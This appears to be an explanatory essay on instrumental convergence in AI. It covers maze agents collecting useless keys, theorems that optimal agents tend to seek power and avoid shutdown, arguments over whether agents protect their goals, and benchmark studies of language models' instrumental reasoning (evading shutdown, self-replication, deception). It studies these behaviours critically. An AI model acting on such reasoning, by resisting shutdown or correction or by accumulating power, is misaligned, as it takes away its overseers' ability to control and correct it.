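The agent that collects useless keys may have learned to treat keys as a terminal goal. It may instead be relying on an estimate of their value that was right in the training mazes but is wrong in the new ones, like the stale values discussed earlier. Or it may approach keys out of habit, without any goal.

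The tests alone don't settle this, because neither the maze agent nor the shield collectors kept learning during them. Even an agent that would have dropped a mistaken estimate after a few worse-than-expected results had no chance to do so.

Langosco and colleagues' maze displays the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those images instead of opening the remaining chests. This is evidence for a habit of moving toward anything that looks like a key, rather than a goal of having keys, because the agent already had the keys shown there.

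Langosco and colleagues also applied a formal test for goals, which compares how well two kinds of explanation predict a path through a grid. In one, an agent is trying to reach some square. In the other, a *device* follows a fixed rule based on the kind of cell in front of it. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths leading to the goal's old position. But the researchers had constructed these paths themselves to imitate a trained agent, and their devices responded only to the cell in front of them. A device that could detect the whole maze and always moved toward the nearest key would be much harder to tell from an agent with a goal.

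Later work makes a simple reflex a less likely explanation, at least in one kind of maze. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Most had a second stage of training with another object as the goal. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first.

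Each object received a score for each agent, based on three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had never required the agents to rank objects, yet their choices were largely consistent. Preferences would explain this consistency, but so would habits of different strengths for approaching crosses and red things.

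Further training corrects a mistaken pursuit only if the agent's mistakes leave it something to learn from. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent that never stopped learning earned a reward of 1 for every tree it cut down, and trees grew back more slowly when few remained. The agent first learned to cut trees as fast as it could, which destroyed nearly all of them. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave the last few standing. When the researchers allowed regrowth to fall to zero, the trees died out and the agent could never recover.

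Further training can correct the agent in this way only if the reward function is right. So if an agent loses interest in keys as training continues, it wasn't following a conflated reward, but it may have had a mistaken estimate or a habit.

### Whether means harden into ends

All of this assumes a clear difference between valuing something as a means and valuing it as an end. AI alignment researchers disagree about how sharp the difference is.

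John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that terminal and instrumental goals differ in structure. Someone whose only aim in life is to bake one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But when the baker runs out of cocoa powder and goes to get more, the trip is pointless if the oven melts once the cocoa is in hand, or if the eggs break in the rush to the shop. Getting cocoa is only a means, so the baker has to do it without spoiling anything else the cake requires.

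These limits apply more widely in a restaurant, where the cake is a means to the restaurant's success. The chef doesn't know what the next customers will order, so he or she avoids wasting ingredients that other dishes may need. Other chefs work there too, so the chef should put the eggs back where the others will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost any dish. A chef who cared only about the cake might grab as much of these as possible, but one who cared about the restaurant would keep them available for everyone.

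On this view, conflating instrumental with terminal value is harmful because it removes the limits on pursuing the means. An agent that values the instrumental state only as a step toward the terminal one has a reason to leave it, and rewarding the agent for being there takes that reason away.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI that has only limited, instrumental goals and no terminal goal. They acknowledge that a chef's consideration for colleagues may not extend to a taxi driver in another city. They answer that the AI could stay out of the way of most goals by not interfering with whatever most people's plans depend on. But in an MDP without reward, every state has a value of zero, so an agent with no ends of its own would have to learn from other people how much each means matters. That brings back the problem of inferring values from choices.

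Richard Ngo considers the distinction between means and ends confused and compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change because they came early, and so many later genes depend on them that replacing them would be difficult. Their stability doesn't make them an end that a plant's other genes serve. Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. People begin with a few values and find strategies for achieving them, and those strategies become fixed and give rise to further strategies. Ngo would therefore describe a goal by how much power it has over other goals and how easily something else could replace it.

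Critics point out that beliefs still separate means from ends, since people give up a means once they stop believing it works, as in the earlier penicillin example. Means also don't always become ends. Many people work for money for years without coming to love the job. Critics also compare goals to the staff of a growing company. The founders hire people to help with their aims and dismiss those who stop helping, but some employees become hard to remove and start to change the company's purpose. The founders would prevent this if they could do so without giving anything up, and a sufficiently capable agent might likewise keep its means from becoming ends.

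Brown and Young's agents partly fit Ngo's description. After the second stage of training, they were still attracted to what they had learned to value in the first, even when it had nothing to do with the second goal. When the two goals shared a color or shape, the agents came to value the shared feature more and learned less about the new feature. But the agents had been rewarded directly for reaching both goals, so this shows that early ends can persist, not that means turn into ends.

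In a fully specified MDP the distinction is exact, because reward and value are different functions. A trained network need not store its ends separately, so it is better described in degrees, as Ngo does. Researchers could measure the degree by removing the chests. If an agent that could see the chests were gone collected 30 keys, down from 100 before the change, then roughly 30 percent of its key-seeking no longer depended on them.

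### Whether a language model would hoard keys

Thorstad accepts that a simple agent may come to collect keys for their own sake, but doubts that a language model would. Language models are trained on text about nearly every subject, including how keys relate to locks, and any current model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. Thorstad proposed collecting keys and ignoring the chests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused on the grounds that the game rewards opened chests.

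That answer shows that the model understood the rule when someone stated it, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had to work out the rule from mazes in which every key was useful. Shah and colleagues gave a comparable task to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten examples of evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6, and in each one the computer asked for the two unknown values before it answered. Asking is a means of finding out what a letter stands for. When they gave Gopher 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before giving the answer, although the prompt told it to answer once it knew every value.

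Gopher dates from 2021, and newer models do better in a test of temporary goals. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The models first pursued one goal as a means to their main goal, and were then supposed to return to the main goal. All four strayed further from it when they had spent longer on the first goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025. These models consistently recognized when to switch, and most then followed the main goal closely.

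Models that recognized the right goal didn't always act on it. Menon and colleagues also had models take over from a weaker one that had failed to switch from cutting emissions to making profits. In the longer version, most of them invested new money for profit but didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. Thorstad argues from what a model can explain to what it will do, but these results show that the two can differ.

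These results don't show that the models acquired a new terminal goal. The old shares came from another model's decisions, and nothing in the experiment changed the models' weights. A closer parallel to keys and chests would be to train a language-model agent on long tasks where some resource always helps, then test it where that resource is plainly useless. If the model kept collecting the resource while correctly explaining that the resource had no use, Thorstad's objection would fail for that model.

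## Why resources and options are useful for many different goals

Money, energy and computing time help with almost anything, so agents with very different goals could all use them, whereas a key does little except open chests. Von Wieser similarly distinguished two kinds of production goods. *Cost goods*, such as coal, wood, the common metals and unskilled labor, are easy to get and go into many different products. *Monopoly goods* are scarce compared with the demand for them, and each usually belongs to one industry. Examples are a vineyard in an exceptional position and a secret manufacturing process.

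A good can have many uses and still have a low value. Wieser imagined a stock of iron used to make three kinds of product, with returns of 10, 9 and 8 per unit of iron. The units are interchangeable, so the owner values each one at 8, the return from the least valuable use. Monopoly goods are generally worth more, but their value depends on a single industry. When that industry becomes more profitable, the gain raises the value of its monopoly goods, while the cost goods it shares with other industries hardly change in value. If people lost their taste for wine, vineyards would lose much of their value, but coal, which many industries use, would lose almost none.

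The comparison with a learning agent is only an analogy. In Wieser's economy, iron serves all its uses at once, and producers know what people want. An agent with one goal may need only one of a resource's many uses. The others then matter only if someone is unsure which use the agent will need.

### Whose uncertainty makes versatility valuable

Suppose a reward of 10 is either in a chest or behind a door. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can buy a chest key, a door key or a master key that opens both.

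An agent that knows the reward is in the chest gets 10 with either the chest key or the master key. The master key is therefore worth no more to it than the chest key. V\* depends only on the best plan, so an option that the best plan would never use does not increase V\*.

Now suppose the agent must buy a key today but won't learn where the reward is until tomorrow. If both places are equally likely, its expected reward is 5 with a single-purpose key and 10 with the master key, so it would pay up to 5 more for the master key. The same calculation applies if the agent is unsure what it will want tomorrow. The economist David Kreps gave the standard theory of this *preference for flexibility* in 1979. He considered people who choose a menu now and a meal from it later. If their choices among menus meet certain conditions, they behave as if they were unsure of their own future tastes.

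One of Kreps's conditions is that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it includes, but real menus can violate this. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow points out that a larger menu takes more effort to choose from, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment.

Information is similarly valuable to an uncertain agent. If it could find out where the reward is before buying a single-purpose key, its expected reward would rise from 5 to 10. Tarsney relates this to Good's theorem, which holds that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off in expectation, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway.

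Finally, suppose the agent knows where the reward is, but an observer does not. If all three keys cost the same and the agent breaks ties at random, the observer should expect it to buy the master key half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so the master key is the best guess. But if the master key costs even slightly more than the others, the agent will never buy it, because the agent knows which cheaper key will work, even though the observer does not.

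A designer can also make an agent uncertain about its objective on purpose. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, models a game in which the agent does not know its objective at first and a person tells it later. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing its expected performance over all plausible objectives, so it has a reason not to break equipment it may need later.

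### POWER, an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measured how useful a state is across many goals. Their measure, POWER, is the state's average optimal value over a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average over R of [V\*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from the distribution, and V\*_R(s) is the optimal value of state s under R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total of later rewards into a weighted average, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

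Suppose an agent faces two doors, each opening into a hallway. The first hallway leads to one end state and the second to three, and the agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters. Only the end states give rewards, and each one's reward per step is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

In the first hallway, POWER is the average of one such number, which is 1/2. In the second, it is the average of the highest of three such numbers, which is 3/4. In general, the highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second door is optimal for 3/4 of the reward functions.

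The first 3/4 is an average reward and the second is a share of goals, and these two quantities can differ. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.5 under every goal, while another gives 10 under one goal in ten and nothing under the rest. The second state has twice the POWER, but the first is better under nine goals in ten. Turner and colleagues likewise give an environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions.

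POWER also depends on how long an agent can use an option. In one of their examples, with the same uniform rewards, an agent that can move between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3. If it can stay in only one of them, it can visit the other at most every second step, and its POWER in the state where it can stay falls to about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

Each agent in the two-door example knows its own reward function and heads for the end state it likes best. None of them is trying to maximize POWER. But an agent that would learn its reward function only in the hallway would choose the second door for its POWER.

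### Swapping the rewards

The second door's share of 3/4 does not require uniform rewards. If a reward function gives 0.9 to the end state behind the first door, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 to those behind the second, the first door is optimal. Swapping the 0.9 with any of the other three numbers makes the second door optimal. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four end states, 18 put the 0.9 behind the second door.

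Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements a reward function's *orbit*, and count how many reward functions in it make one action better than another. Their general theorem compares the patterns of discounted visits, introduced with the linear program, that two actions make possible. One action offers at least as many options as another if it allows a copy of every pattern that the other allows, where a copy is the same pattern with the labels of some pairs of states swapped. The first action is then better under at least as many reward functions in the orbit as the second, whatever the original reward function.

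The theorem covers both which action leads to more POWER and which action is optimal, and it holds at every discount factor. The optimality result applies only if the agent has no other route to the states that the two actions lead to. The POWER result applies only if the agent cannot return to its starting state after taking the action with fewer options.

A copy must also match in timing, and this condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose the first door opens directly onto its end state, while the second still opens into a hallway. The second door now takes an extra step without reward, and relabeling states cannot remove the delay. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the second door is optimal for 0.75 × γ of the goals. That is 67.5 percent when γ is 0.9 and 37.5 percent when γ is 0.5.

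Delays do not matter to agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time (the case γ = 1). Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one and neither set shares states with the other outcomes that could be best.

The main application is to shutdown, which researchers often model as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of many other states, it will avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of its rewards. In Pac-Man, one direction leads straight to a ghost and a "game over" state, while others keep thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's score.

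Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### Agents that do not optimize

The swapping argument only requires that an agent's choices change in the corresponding way when someone rearranges its rewards, so the agent does not have to find the best option. Turner calls decision procedures with this property *parametrically retargetable* and extends the results to a wide range of them.

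An agent that chooses at random among the end states with a reward of at least 0.6, or among all four if none qualifies, often misses the best one. Over all 24 rearrangements of any four rewards, it still ends up behind the second door three times in four on average. The argument does not apply to an agent that always takes the first door, whatever its rewards, because that agent is not retargetable.

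Turner adds that useful training processes are often retargetable, and that the tendency grows with the amount of power at stake. If the second door led to nine end states instead of three, the share would rise from 75 to 90 percent. Whether trained networks behave this way is a separate empirical question.

### Power without a sum of rewards

These theorems about MDPs assume that an agent's goal is a sum of rewards over time. Tarsney drops this assumption and lets the agent assign any utility to the final outcomes of a finite decision tree. Some branches of the tree depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there.

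The observer knows very little about the agent's utilities. The observer considers every rearrangement of them equally likely, gives every range of utility functions some probability, and is almost certain that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Without money, the agent can give any one a probability of 40 percent, leaving 30 percent for each of the others. With money, it can give any one 60 percent, leaving 20 percent for each of the others. Unless the agent is indifferent among all three outcomes, it will prefer to have the money and will accept some small loss or risk to get it. Tarsney proves that this holds whenever one set of lotteries lies in the interior of another. If the larger set contains the smaller one but not in its interior, some agents gain nothing from the larger set, but an agent with random utilities is still more likely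 to choose it.

Tarsney applies this to survival. If an agent could, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would follow its death, then surviving gives it every lottery that dying would, and usually more. Information likewise adds lotteries without removing any. The case for resources is weaker, because it assumes that resources help with every possible goal.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney also compares sets of lotteries after swapping the labels of outcomes. Under this comparison, having more options does not always make an action more likely. In one example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, respectively. Going down lets the agent choose either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Although going down offers more options, agents that prefer the first outcome to the second go up, and those with the opposite preference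 go down. The observer should therefore consider going up and going down equally likely.

We cannot rank some positions without knowing more about the agent's goals. With four possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 has an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. If it values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it can expect 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Tarsney uses examples like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

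The ranking problem matters less for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could be in a better position than that, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a real chance of getting such power, and may predict little about agents in a world where many others also hold power.

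Even then, whether the agent should try for absolute power depends heavily on what it would be giving up. Suppose that success would lead to its best outcome, with a utility of 1, and failure to its worst, with a utility of 0. If the agent's present prospects are worth 0.9, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90 percent, but if they are worth 0.3, a chance above 30 percent is enough.

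### Whether random goals favor resources

Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. Gallow considers an agent that may care about anything, including how it reaches an outcome, and assigns each complete course of events a random desirability, independent of the others. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, but Gallow still finds three biases.

The agent is less likely to choose acts that leave more to chance. A gamble's value is an average over its possible results, so it is less likely than the value of a certain prize to be very high, and the gamble is somewhat less often the best option. Suppose the agent can take one of two certain prizes or a coin flip between two others, and the desirabilities of all four prizes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The coin flip is best about 30 percent of the time, and each certain prize is best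 about 35 percent of the time.

The agent is also more likely to choose actions that leave it more options later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of three later ones, it will wait under 3/4 of its possible desires, as with the two doors. The same reasoning implies a bias toward keeping its desires. Suppose an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two outcomes, while new desires would commit it to one of them. Keeping its desires is then better two times in three, because each of the three possible histories is equally likely to be the best, and the agent keeps its desires in two of them.

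Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or better cognition. For example, the option that leads to more choices is not always safer. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably choose roulette.

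A commenter on Gallow's draft objected to comparing single plans. Each plan that starts with the second door is as likely to be preferred as the one plan that starts with the first, but three of the four plans start with the second. The commenter expected the same pattern with acquiring technology, since most goals would benefit from more control over the future. Gallow answered that more plans may begin with acquiring technology, but those plans also leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which effect would be larger.

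The commenter then proposed a test without either effect. The world is predictable, and an agent that spends its first step on technology can make every later change to the world ten times as large. The agent has the same number of actions with or without the technology. The commenter still expected most random goals to favor getting the technology, but acknowledged that this depends somewhat on how one draws the goals.

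The disagreement is largely about whether similar histories have similar value. If each history's value is independent of the others', dying in the third round of roulette is as likely to be what the agent wants as anything else, and nothing is merely a means to something else. But if goals concern features that many histories share, such as the number of chests opened, an agent that survives with better tools can usually achieve more. Most goals a designer would choose concern such features, which favors the commenter's side.

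Gallow has a second objection that does not depend on how we draw the desires. A means can be valuable to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but becoming one would take too much time. In the two-door example, if using the second door reduces the agent's reward by 0.25 per step, the share of goals that favor that door falls from 75 to about 50 percent. If the reduction is 0.5, the share falls to 27 percent.

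### From wanting power to taking it from everyone

Thorstad argues that a tendency to pursue power would not be enough to show that AI threatens humanity. The argument also needs the claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, which Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. Most people pursue money and other forms of power to some extent, but very few want to rule the world.

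The two-door example also gives some reason to expect that extra options become less valuable as an agent gets more of them. Adding a second end state raises the average best reward by 1/6, but adding a tenth end state raises it by less than 0.01. Wieser's iron example is similar, since as the stock grows, the extra iron goes into less and less valuable uses. An agent with plenty of options therefore gains little from more, and even a modest concern for people could outweigh that gain.

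Some goals have no such limit. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and can always use more computers. If it wants the digits strongly enough, the gain from more computers will outweigh any harm to people. Thorstad calls this *rapid swamping* and asks why we should expect developers to deploy agents with such goals.

At most, the shutdown theorems suggest that an agent with a harmful goal would resist attempts to turn it off. They do not suggest that an agent's goal will be harmful, since, as Thorstad notes, an agent could seek POWER to save the whales.

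One agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, where each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend can therefore get any pizza they want. Their power conflicts only when they want different things and stop giving way to each other.

Thorstad also objects to counting options. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. It can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so designers could make agents safe just by adding states. If the reply is that an intelligent agent would see that these states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also undermines the argument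 about shutdown.

In the two-door example, if the three end states behind the second door always have equal reward, that door is optimal for only half of the goals. Having three states to choose from is an advantage only to the extent that the agent's goals distinguish between them. Someone who thinks that agents would avoid shutdown can still argue that staying on allows differences that matter to most goals, while Dreamland does not. That argument relies on an assumption about which goals are likely, which symmetry alone does not support.

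Thorstad's last objection is to rearranging an agent's values at all. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though most rearrangements of its values would lead it to do something else. Similarly, Thorstad would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements that favor a crime but does not make Thorstad more likely to commit one.

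Turner and colleagues partly agree. They count every rearrangement equally, but note that some may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers try to specify good reward functions. Even so, they say, it may be hard to find reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney points out that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming, without claiming that the goals of future AI systems will be random. The count is a reasonable starting point for an observer who knows nothing about how an agent acquired its goals, but evidence about the agent's training should carry more weight.

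### Whether agents would protect their goals

Bostrom's list of convergent means includes protecting one's final goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require this. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Once an agent gives up a goal, failing to pursue it is not irrational, because the agent never neglects a required means to a goal it has at the time. Whether it had good reason to change its goal is a matter of choosing ends, and the convergence thesis concerns only the choice of means.

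An agent decides whether to give up a goal while it still has that goal. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 from opening chests, and someone offers it a program that would make it want to collect shells instead. If it judges the whole future by its present goal, it will refuse, because it would lose that 10 by installing the program. If it judges each period by the goal it will have then, it will accept whenever shells are easier to get. An agent that looks only one step ahead may be indifferent to the offer.

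The agents in the theorems above judge the future by their present goals. V\*_R scores every later step with the same R, and Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will not change. An online post discusses the paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* under the same title. One reader of the post suspected that the dispute was only over the word "goal". This reader thought that the agents to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and that such an agent would not willingly stop wanting it.

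Southan and colleagues are right that instrumental rationality alone does not require an agent to keep its goals. But their argument is less reassuring about the agents people are likely to build, because a system meant to carry out long plans will probably evaluate future outcomes by its present goal.

### From one goal to many

When an observer knows an agent's goal, Menger's loss rule gives the value of a means as the difference between two values of V\*. An observer who has only a list of possible goals can calculate this difference for each one and take an average:

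expected loss = Σ P(g) × [V\*_g(with the means) − V\*_g(without it)]

Here P(g) is the probability that the agent has goal g. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The difference in brackets gives one such account.

For an agent facing the two doors, the best of the four end states is worth 4/5 on average. Removing the second door lowers that average to 1/2, a loss of 0.3, while removing the first lowers it to 3/4, a loss of only 0.05. Menger's rule applies exactly here, and it explains why versatile means matter under so many goals. A means gets some value from every goal it serves, equal to what an agent with that goal would lose without it.

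The expected loss is an observer's average over the goals an agent might have, so a particular agent may not be willing to give up that much to keep a door open. An agent whose favorite end state is behind the second door loses nothing if the first door closes. An agent should use the average to decide how much to give up only if it is unsure which goal it will have.

Imputation does not determine how likely an agent is to have each goal. Suppose a resource is worth 10 to an agent with either of two goals, and nothing to an agent with a third. If all three goals are equally likely, the expected loss from losing the resource is about 6.7. If training produces the third goal 98 percent of the time, the expected loss is only 0.2. Wieser could start from what people actually wanted, but for an artificial agent, the probabilities depend on how its developers trained it.

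## Evidence from trained agents and language models

Training rules out many possible goals, because most would not have led to the behavior that earned reward. The power-seeking theorems still count those goals. Researchers have since extended the theorems to trained agents. They have also tested language models by asking about their preferences and by observing what they do when they have work to finish.

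The results bear on three claims that need separate evidence. The first, *means track ends*, is that an agent values a means only while it serves the agent's goal. The second, *means outlive ends*, is that an agent keeps pursuing a means after it stops helping, like the agent that collected keys it had no chests for. The third, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with different goals pursue the same means. An agent that resists shutdown until its task is done and then switches off is evidence for the first claim, but because it is only one agent with one goal, it provides little evidence about the third.

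### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. For CoinRun, the set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level, because the two coincided throughout training.

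Training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards turns one goal compatible with training into another. The swapping argument behind the power-seeking theorems therefore still works, as long as it swaps only the rewards of unvisited states.

Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar situation can either shut down or settle permanently in one of three rooms. Shutting down gives its reward once, while a room gives its reward at every step, so when γ is 0.9 a room is worth ten times its per-step reward. If a goal assigns 50 to shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms, the agent shuts down, because the best room is worth only 30. Swapping the 50 with any room's reward makes that room worth 500, so the agent stays on. Each goal that favors shutdown yields three goals that favor staying on in this way, and no two shutdown goals yield the same one. At least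 three quarters of the compatible goals therefore favor staying on. With n rooms, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

The true share can be far higher. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for only one goal in 4,000. Most of that imbalance comes from the assumption that shutdown gives its reward only once. If it gave its reward at every step, as a room does, it would be best for one goal in four.

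Krakovna and Kramar's result assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. It also assumes that states and actions are finite, the discount factor is high, and the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state from training. Rewards also can't be negative. If shutdown is worth −1 and the rooms −2, −3 and −4 per step, moving the −1 to a room makes that room worth −10 in total, because the agent receives it at every step, and the agent still prefers to shut down.

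Random choice among compatible goals is the hardest of these assumptions to accept. Most CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level instead of spreading across all those goals. Networks carry over what they have learned about familiar features, so an agent that learned to stop when someone presses a red button would probably stop for a red button in a new building, whereas the theorem allows any reward there. The theorem does support a limited form of the claim that different goals yield the same means, because most of the goals compatible with training would favor staying on. Good behavior in training therefore doesn't guarantee shutdown elsewhere, but n/(n + 1) is not an estimate of what a particular network will do.

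### What stated preferences show about imputation

A language model trained without a critic has no separate value function for researchers to inspect, but they can ask it to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had them pick one. They asked about each pair in both orders and then fitted a utility to every outcome. Since models sometimes contradict themselves, each utility is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

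P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 percent of the time.

To test whether models value some outcomes as means, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two end states. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending with a probability of 70 percent and the other with a probability of 20 percent. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 7 and 2. For each process, they found the end rewards whose value function best fit the model's utilities for the four states, then measured the remaining error. Two adjustable rewards cannot fit every set of four utilities, so a small error is evidence that the model values the starting states as means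 to the end states.

The error fell substantially as models became more capable. When the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the error stayed high even for capable models, so the method's flexibility alone does not explain the good fit.

This is evidence that means track ends in models' stated preferences, but it is weaker evidence about how the values got there. People who write about studying already value it for the exams it helps them pass, and a model could copy that value from their text without imputing it from the value of passing. Either way, its utilities would fit the realistic probabilities and not the unrealistic ones. A devaluation test could separate these explanations. A model that imputes value should assign less utility to studying, but not to passing, once told that studying cannot affect the result.

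A model also gives up nothing when it chooses between two letters. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time, so the fitted utilities predict free choices, though far from perfectly.

Other results in the same study concern the means on Bostrom's list. Models moderately favored outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and this preference didn't change with scale. Larger models turned strongly against coercive power. Larger models also objected more to future changes in their own values, as one would expect if agents protect their goals.

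But the larger models' utilities also became more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. If the models already have similar goals, we can't conclude from their agreement about means that different goals lead to the same means.

### Scoring what a model writes

InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025) is a benchmark built to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behavior, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. The model writes a response to each task, and a second model judges whether the response expresses the kind of instrumental reasoning the task tests for.

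In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its later training. They tested 16 saved versions, or *checkpoints*. The model learned first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization), and finally from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as instrumental.

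| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference optimization | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The intervals are wide because each task accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the rate. Comparing responses to the same tasks after supervised fine-tuning and in the final model gives a clearer result. Of the 19 responses that counted as instrumental after fine-tuning, 13 no longer did in the final model, and only three new ones appeared. The paper's abstract and main text give slightly different p-values for this decline, all between 0.009 and 0.03. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, but the researchers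 tested only the two endpoints, so it is unknown whether the rate also rose in between.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking the answer to a math problem gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Reinforcement learning may also have made instrumental responses rarer without removing the model's ability to produce them.

The judging is a more serious weakness than the number of tasks. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75 percent of responses on average, from 55.3 percent at step 200 to 88.2 percent for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues call this moderate agreement and suggest that the final model's responses are easier to classify. But a judge that found no instrumental reasoning anywhere would have agreed with GPT-4o on 68.3 percent of responses on average, and on 88.2 percent for the final model. The average gap between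 the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score, both after supervised fine-tuning and at the end, as it would if the second judge had always answered 0. Gemini therefore seems to have found hardly any of the instrumental reasoning whose rise and fall GPT-4o recorded.

The prompts also create problems. In one, an AI organizing a climate conference is asked how it would handle skeptics and invited to include steps that people might not notice right away. A model that lists such steps may just be answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues checked for this by labeling prompts that sounded harmful, served a social good or presented people as obstacles. Together these features explained about 15 percent of the variation in scores, and removing a linear effect of harmful framing left the final decline unchanged. The study also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning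 model can use up before it reaches a plan.

The experiment tests whether more reinforcement learning produces more instrumental behavior, a prediction people often draw from the claim that different goals yield the same means. In this model, and by GPT-4o's scores, the prediction held early in training and then failed. The experiment doesn't test the claim itself directly, because it doesn't vary the model's goals.

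### Shutdown before and after the task

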